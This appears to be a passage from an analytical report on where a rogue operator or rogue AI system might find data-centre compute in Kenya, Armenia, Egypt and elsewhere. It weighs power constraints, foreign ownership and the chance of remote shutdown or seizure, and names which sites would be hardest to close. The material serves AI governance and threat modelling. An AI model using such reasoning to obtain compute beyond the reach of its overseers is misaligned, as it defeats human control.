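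Smaller projects have continued. *Kenya's $1 Billion Microsoft-G42 Data Centre Project Stalls Over Power Supply Constraints* reports that Nxtra, part of the phone company Airtel Africa, is building a 44 MW data center near Nairobi, about twice the power a mid-size cluster needs. A large cluster would add roughly 8% to Kenya's record peak demand and use a fifth of Olkaria's output. This might be possible, but the cluster would compete with homes and factories for power. A frontier cluster would use half as much power as the whole country. Whitehead (2026), in *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa*, describes a plan to avoid the grid entirely, but it is still only a proposal.

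A rogue operator wouldn't need the payment guarantees that Microsoft wanted, because it would use the chips itself. For a mid-size cluster, Kenya might suit it better than Kazakhstan, since the chips need no license and the undersea cables are close. Its main worry would be the Kenyan government's response once somebody found the site.

### Sites that answer to another country

Host countries only partly control many of these data centers. The Armenian cluster belongs to Firebird, a San Francisco company, and runs on chips licensed by the US government. ServerNews' *Firebird готовится превратить Армению в американский ИИ-хаб* (2026) reports that Firebird has reserved 20% of its capacity for local users and will rent the rest to foreign companies. If one of those customers turned out to be a front for a rogue AI system, Firebird could close the account remotely.

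Storing data locally doesn't change who supplies the machines. Egypt's first AI data center keeps its customers' data inside the country, but *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory* notes that its chips come from Nvidia and that its operator, Cassava, is headquartered in Britain and has funding from an American government lender. An American or British court could probably exercise authority over such a site more easily than over a locally owned one.

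Foreign governments can also set conditions before the chips arrive. The United Arab Emirates agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers in return for Nvidia's chips, according to The Straits Times.

The host government can still tax, inspect and regulate a data center on its soil, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out. Brookings warns that the government may also order the owner to hand over data or change how the site operates. If the government is weak, a militia may be able to make the same demands at gunpoint. The owner could then revoke passwords and erase the models remotely, but it couldn't take back the chips.

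Anyone who seized the site would also have to replace the foreign staff, who tend to leave early in a conflict. Lafarge's foreign staff left Syria two years before Islamic State took the company's plant there. Local technicians might keep already trained models running on the captured servers for a while, but training a new one would probably require a foreign patron who could send engineers.

The foreign owner could also be Chinese. Pressure on the site would then have to go through Beijing, and American courts and suppliers would have much less influence over it. If a site had a local owner, local staff and smuggled chips, only the host government would have the legal authority to close it, and in a country like Libya the government might not be able to.
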